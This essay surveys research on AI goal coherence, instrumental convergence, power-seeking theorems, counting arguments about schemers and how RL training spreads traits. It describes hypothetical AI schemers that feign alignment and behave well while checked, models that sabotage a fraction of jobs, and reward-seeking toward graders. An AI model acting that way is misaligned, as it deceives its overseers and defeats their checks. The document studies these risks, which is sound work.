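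On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument may be able to support more of the available answers than a short one can. If so, the correlation would be due to the questions rather than the models, and would be weaker evidence about how models will fail at other long tasks.

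The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but similar or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. In the mathematical task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. In a summary they revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

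Averaging several attempts made o4-mini's errors less variable. With E independent attempts, the variance falls to about 1/E of its original size. Averaging works for multiple-choice questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.

### Variable errors and incoherent goals

Variation between attempts is neither necessary nor sufficient for incoherent goals. A beginner at chess may want to win every game yet lose each one in a different way. The traveler with circular preferences among Memphis, Chicago and New York could buy the same sequence of tickets on every attempt, and her preferences would still be incoherent.

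RobertM makes a related criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post. Error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance, so a model that almost never fails can score close to 1, while a useless model that always gives the same answer scores 0. A high score does not reassure RobertM that a very capable system would not pursue a harmful goal. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

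Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the failures of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do. He also thinks it would be better if errors were mostly variable, because copies of a model would then not all pursue the same wrong goal, or pursue one for very long. The errors of a deceptive model that consistently worked towards its own ends would show up as bias.

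That last claim holds only if the model misbehaves often enough. Suppose a model sabotages one job in ten, always in the same way and for the same purpose, and does the other nine correctly. Its results resemble the last row of the table, where nine-tenths of the error counts as variance even though every wrong answer is the same. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a similar problem when the measure is applied to multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's most common answer is correct, the measure counts nearly all its error as variance, however rarely the model gets the question wrong.

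The same study tried four other measures of consistency, and on all four the largest model in every family was more consistent than the smallest, whereas error-incoherence rose for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) also found that when larger models made mistakes, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. These results make it doubtful that models become less consistent as they grow, at least on fixed questions.

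Errors can vary because a model loses track of its instructions. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, suggests this is the main reason errors vary more in long tasks. A model may read a warning at the start of a job and fail to use it thousands of words later, much as Smith forgot the danger of a lit match while looking into the gasoline tank. The post proposes repeating the warning just before the model decides. If the model then acts correctly, its goal was probably intact and the original warning had stopped affecting its choices. This is a good test, but the post reports no results from it.

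### Roles, long projects and newer models

None of these experiments can show what a model's final goals are, or whether it has any. An actor who stayed in character could give answers that fit a utility function perfectly, but the function would describe the character's preferences. Language models learn from text by many people and can adopt many roles, so a coherent set of answers may belong to the role that the prompt brings out. To test whether the preferences extend beyond that role, researchers would have to change the role and see which preferences remained.

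A forced choice also cannot reveal a preferential gap directly, because the model has to pick something. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' firmer choices as a sign of more complete preferences, but a model with a gap could look just as decisive by following a fixed rule for breaking ties. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether a model that had been evenly divided now reliably chooses it. The ladders nearly do this, but they do not distinguish a gap from an ordinary inconsistency.

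The experiments also provide little evidence about how models handle long projects. A model that ranks 500 outcomes consistently might still abandon a goal halfway through a month's work, and one that fails the ladder test might pursue its goal until it succeeds. Testing this would require giving a model a goal, real obstacles and chances to give up, then tracking its behaviour for weeks.

The models named here date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and more capable ones have come out since. More capable models had fewer cycles in some of the experiments, but larger models did not reliably do better on the ladders. No one can therefore say whether the newer models are more coherent without running the same tests on them.

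## What do possible minds tell us about the AI systems people will build?

Researchers can test existing language models, but not future systems. Some writers try to predict what future systems will be like by reasoning about the whole range of possible minds. They claim, for example, that most possible minds would be irrational, or that agents with most possible goals would want power. These arguments go from "such a mind could exist" to "such a mind is likely", and that step needs a further premise.

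There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order a deck of 52 cards, so the chance that a thorough shuffle leaves the cards in perfect order is about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. A new deck from the factory is almost certainly in order already. The same orders are possible in both cases, but how likely each one is depends on how the deck got its order.

For minds, a measure has to supply these weights. Counting every mind once does not give "most" a fixed meaning in an infinite collection, because the proportion depends on the order in which the minds are listed. If the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4, …, half of them are even. If the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …, a third are. Limiting the size of the minds makes the collection finite but biases the count toward the longest programs. Among all programs of up to a trillion bits, about half are exactly a trillion bits long, because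 each extra bit doubles the number of programs. Yudkowsky could use the number of such minds to cast doubt on claims about all of them, but we cannot infer from it which ones to expect.

### How rare are consistent preferences?

In *Most Minds are Irrational*, David Manheim tries to make precise the intuition that almost all possible minds are irrational. He starts with an agent that prefers one item of every pair among k items. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs and two ways to decide each, so the agent could have any of

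2^(k(k−1)/2)

patterns of preference. Manheim counts a pattern as rational only if it contains no cycle, since a cycle makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump. A pattern without cycles puts all the items in a single order from best to worst, and there are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 such orders. With three items, for example, there are 8 patterns. Two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), and the other 6 are orders.

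| Items | Patterns of preference | Patterns without a cycle | Share without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

The share falls quickly because each new item adds many pairs. Going from 10 items to 11 multiplies the number of patterns by 1,024 but the number of orders by only 11. Letting the agent have no preference between some items would raise the share, but Manheim expects it to stay tiny for long lists.

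As a forecast, this count can be badly misleading. Only about 1 in 10³⁶⁴¹⁹ patterns of preference among 500 items has no cycle, yet the largest language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested on 500 outcomes rarely produced cycles. Random selection would almost certainly never produce such orderly preferences, so whatever process gave the models theirs must have strongly favored orderly patterns.

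Manheim also discusses chess, in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game. If only one of them is best each time, a player who chose among them at random would play perfectly about once in 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, games. Perfect games would be even rarer if the player could try to move any piece to any square and lost immediately after an illegal move, since only 20 of the 16 × 63 = 1,008 possible first moves are legal.

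Perfect play is a harsh standard of rationality, since no grandmaster meets it. Manheim accepts that a player rated 2500 pursues the goal of winning more rationally than one rated 1800. But a program that picks legal moves at random does badly by looser standards too. It has a rating of 255 among amateur chess programs and only occasionally beats even the worst of them.

Manheim himself raises the main objection to these counts, which is that the result depends on how one defines the space of possible agents. His first count includes every pattern of preference, even inconsistent ones. If he had counted only orderings of the items, every agent would have been rational. Including illegal chess moves biases the result in the same way. He thinks the count based on Shannon's 30 reasonable moves is more secure, because perfect chess takes so much computation that we can't simply assume agents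 play it.

The space of all computer programs does not tell us how likely the AI systems people build are to be rational. If we treat whatever a program prints as its goal, every program that finishes running achieves its goal perfectly. The share of programs that are rational is then the share that finish, which no computer can calculate.

### Short rules and long lists

Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, leads to a very different answer. Suppose each of 100 items has a number on it, and the rule "prefer the larger number" takes 40 bits in some programming language. A program that lists a preference for each of the 4,950 pairs might need 30 bits of instructions plus one bit per pair, or 4,980 bits in all. If a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the short rule has weight 2⁻⁴⁰ and each list has weight 2⁻⁴⁹⁸⁰. There are 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ lists, so their combined weight is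 2⁻³⁰.

The lists still outweigh the rule by about 1,000 to 1, but that is far less than the odds of about 10¹³³² to 1 against a pattern without cycles when every pattern counted equally. The new odds also don't depend on the number of items, whereas the old ones got worse with every item. If the rule took only 25 bits, it would outweigh all the lists together by 32 to 1. So whether most of these agents have consistent preferences can depend on which programming language we use to measure length.

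Short rules can still produce inconsistent preferences. For example, if an odd number of items are arranged in a circle, an agent could prefer whichever of any two items is less than halfway round the circle clockwise from the other. With three items, this gives the same cycle as rock, paper, scissors. The rule is just as short for 1,001 items, where it produces a huge number of cycles. Favoring short programs therefore favors agents whose preferences have some pattern, but the pattern need not be rational.

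Developers do not pick programs at random, with or without a preference for shorter ones. Manheim suggests studying the agents that an optimization process produces, such as the chess players companies make by training a language model on game records. These clearly play better than random players. He does not work out the mathematics, which would require a theory of what different training methods produce.

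### What would an agent with unknown goals do?

Claims about which goals AI systems will have raise the same difficulty. Armstrong argues that people could build agents with almost any goal, but this doesn't tell us which goals the agents will have. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict what agents will do without knowing their final goals. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals, improving their own abilities and acquiring resources. For example, more electricity would help both a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure malaria.

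This is a claim about instrumentally rational agents. A mind that wanted paperclips but never worked out how to get them would have no tendency to collect steel. Even if power is useful for most goals, that doesn't show that most possible minds would seek it unless most of them are also good at choosing means, and on some measures hardly any are.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals from the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines the two. Owning a bank would help most people pay for their holidays, but hardly anybody tries to acquire one for that reason, because it would cost far more than a holiday. To infer that an agent is likely to pursue something useful, one has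 to consider what else the agent could do and the drawbacks of each option.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent called Sia if her desires were chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality would bias her choices in three ways.

- **She tends to keep more choices open.** Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If Sia values each of the four outcomes independently, her favorite is behind the second door three times out of four.
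- **She tends to leave less to chance.** Suppose she can have outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She will pick the coin toss only 29% of the time, because the average of two values is seldom very high.
- **She tends to preserve her desires.** If her desires changed, her later self would often choose things that she does not now want.

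Gallow finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including survival and acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe. In an online discussion of a draft, he pointed out that the biases can also conflict, because an action that leaves more choices for later makes the future less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

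Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because once an agent stops wanting paperclips, it is not neglecting the means to anything it wants. But Häggström's point still applies before the change, when the agent judges a new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to.

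In the same discussion, Gallow said that critics should object to how he distributes probability over Sia's desires, and he asked which distribution they would use instead. He assumes that we can't learn anything about how much Sia values some outcomes from how much she values others. Most agents that people can imagine building are not like this. An agent that would be pleased by a million paperclips would presumably be pleased by a million and one. If Sia values similar outcomes similarly, some resources could be useful to her in a great many situations, and she might again be biased towards acquiring them. But a critic who argues this has to specify which outcomes count as similar, which requires already knowing something about what the agent wants.

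### Power without a complete ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution. He defines a random agent as an expected utility maximizer whose utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must not change how likely the function is. Every range of utility functions that has any volume must have a nonzero probability. And it must be almost certain that the agent does not value every outcome equally, since an agent that did would have no goals.

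An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. In the simplest of his several versions of this idea, one situation gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. Suppose one path leads to a choice between gin and rum, and another leads only to gin. An agent that is equally likely to prefer either drink takes the first path three times out of four, because it always takes that path if it prefers rum and takes it half the time if it prefers gin. If a situation widens what the agent can achieve in every direction, as a large supply of money might, an agent chosen at random is almost certain to choose it.

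These results support some of Bostrom's examples. A surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. Free information cannot narrow an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney grants that real choices are rarely this simple, since nearly every action closes off some possibilities that another would leave open.

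When each of two options allows something the other does not, there may be no general answer to which gives more power. Suppose, in an example adapted from one of his proofs, that an agent has to choose between two bars that stock the same ten drinks and serve one at random. At the Exclusion Bar, the agent rules out one drink and gets each of the other nine with probability 1/9. At the Favorites Bar, the agent picks one drink to get with probability 3/12 and gets each of the other nine with probability 1/12. The table shows the expected utility of each bar for two agents.

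| Agent | Exclusion Bar | Favorites Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one drink is worth 0, the rest 1) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one drink is worth 1, the rest 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A random agent will probably go to the Exclusion Bar if most agents are easy to please, and to the Favorites Bar if most are hard to please. Both distributions of agents can meet Tarsney's conditions. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the more likely choice for every distribution that meets them. To predict the choice in such cases, we need to know more about where the agent's goals came from.

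Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome cannot do better in any other position, whatever it wants. The same is very nearly true of an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that much power, and much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about how much power an agent would want. States seek power, but they will not necessarily wipe out all their competitors, because they may also care at least a little about people elsewhere.

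Tarsney has shown that part of the claim about power is true for a class of agents, but that class may not include the agents people build. He doubts that sufficiently advanced agents must maximize expected utility. He also does not argue that actual AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that their goals may predictably include a dislike of seeking power.

### The dispute over counting schemers

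Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk rely on counting possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives their general form, in which we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys and so are much more likely to get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. If the Xs are goals that would lead an AI to kill everyone and the Ys are goals compatible with human survival, the conclusion is that, without such a reason, an AI is much more likely to have goals that would lead it to kill everyone.

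The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a similar argument about scheming. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. It could have almost any final goal, because behaving well for now might serve almost any goal, whereas a model that is not a schemer must have acceptable motives. According to the argument, training is likely to produce a schemer because more goals could make a model a schemer than a non-schemer.

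In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning makes false predictions about ordinary machine learning. Suppose a neural network learns to sort pictures into ten categories from 1,000 labeled examples, then sorts 100 new pictures. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new pictures. All are compatible with perfect answers on the first 1,000, but only one is entirely correct. Counting these labelings would suggest that the network will do no better than guessing, and get about 10 of the new pictures right. In practice, networks often get nearly all of them right, because training heavily favors some labelings over others.

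Defenders of counting arguments have conceded that a strict count describes training poorly, because it gives every goal the same weight. A looser version of the argument is only that there are many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know of something that prevents it. But there are also many ways for a network to memorize its examples and learn nothing useful, so the comparison with memorization applies to the looser version too.

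A better reply is that networks handle new pictures well partly because researchers spent years looking for methods that make them do so. Without those methods, people would have been right to expect networks to do badly on new pictures. Researchers can also measure success on new pictures directly, whereas a scheming AI would try to behave well whenever anyone was checking. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is not evidence about which one training will produce. But their comparison does not show that training will produce the intended goal, and it concerns only neural networks, not other ways of making a mind.

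An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows why this remains a worry. They trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards could not have determined which goal the program learned. Counting the possible goals would suggest that the two were equally likely, but the program consistently went right, presumably because that was easier to learn.

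Brown and Young (2026) study such cases more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then observed them in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. Their results suggest that salient features are important, so to predict how an agent will behave in a new environment, we should ask which features stood out during its training.

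### Which traits does training favor?

Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn high rewards more likely. This can also spread traits that the reward does not depend on, if they tend to occur in the same answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 for natural selection. Let s be how strongly a particular answer shows a trait, T the average of s over the answers that the model gives, and ω the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. For any trait that one can detect in the answers themselves, the change in T is

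ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). If a training step makes the agreeing answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the share that agree rises from 50% to 55%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions and told it that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every suggestion on a later test in which all of them were wrong. Following suggestions in training had earned more reward than guessing, which would have been right only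 a quarter of the time. The equation closely matched the rise in this habit, though the experiment involved one small model and a simple task.

A trait that none of a model's answers show cannot spread in this way, even if it would have earned a high reward. The result of training therefore depends on where the model starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this with a simplified model, and one of its themes is that the rich get richer. A behavior that a model already tries often has more chances to earn a reward, so it can become even more common than an equally good behavior that the model rarely tries. Two physically possible minds may score equally well on a task, but training may be able to reach only one of them from a given starting point.

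*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how common a trait is into the contributions of separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that.

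Training on many tasks may favor general strategies because they get more practice. With 1,000 attempts at a single task, a model can become very good at a trick that works only there. If the same 1,000 attempts are split evenly among 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be practiced at most 10 times, while a strategy that works on all of them can improve with every attempt.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to that task. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, provided that it works better on average at first and that improvements in it carry over to other tasks at least as well as improvements in the specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be. The post describes several of the model's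 assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving the skill specific to a task never makes reward-seeking attempts at that task more successful.

A commenter on the post observed that arithmetic also works in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of planning ahead and checking one's work, so varied training could make a model better at choosing how to reach a goal without making it seek reward. Which general strategies the model learns would depend on how often it tries them, how much they help and how quickly it improves at them.

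The evidence on whether real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing while someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but one cannot assume that every model trained by reinforcement learning will show the effect.

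Developers can also benefit from the spread of traits. OpenAI reports that it mixed a small amount of data rewarding traits such as honesty and fairness into a model's broader training. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of separate tests, including tests for deception and for exploiting flaws in the reward. Those tests cover only behavior that somebody thought to check, so they cannot rule out a goal that affects behavior only in other situations. But the results show that a modest change to the training data can affect many traits at once without changing the range of possible minds.
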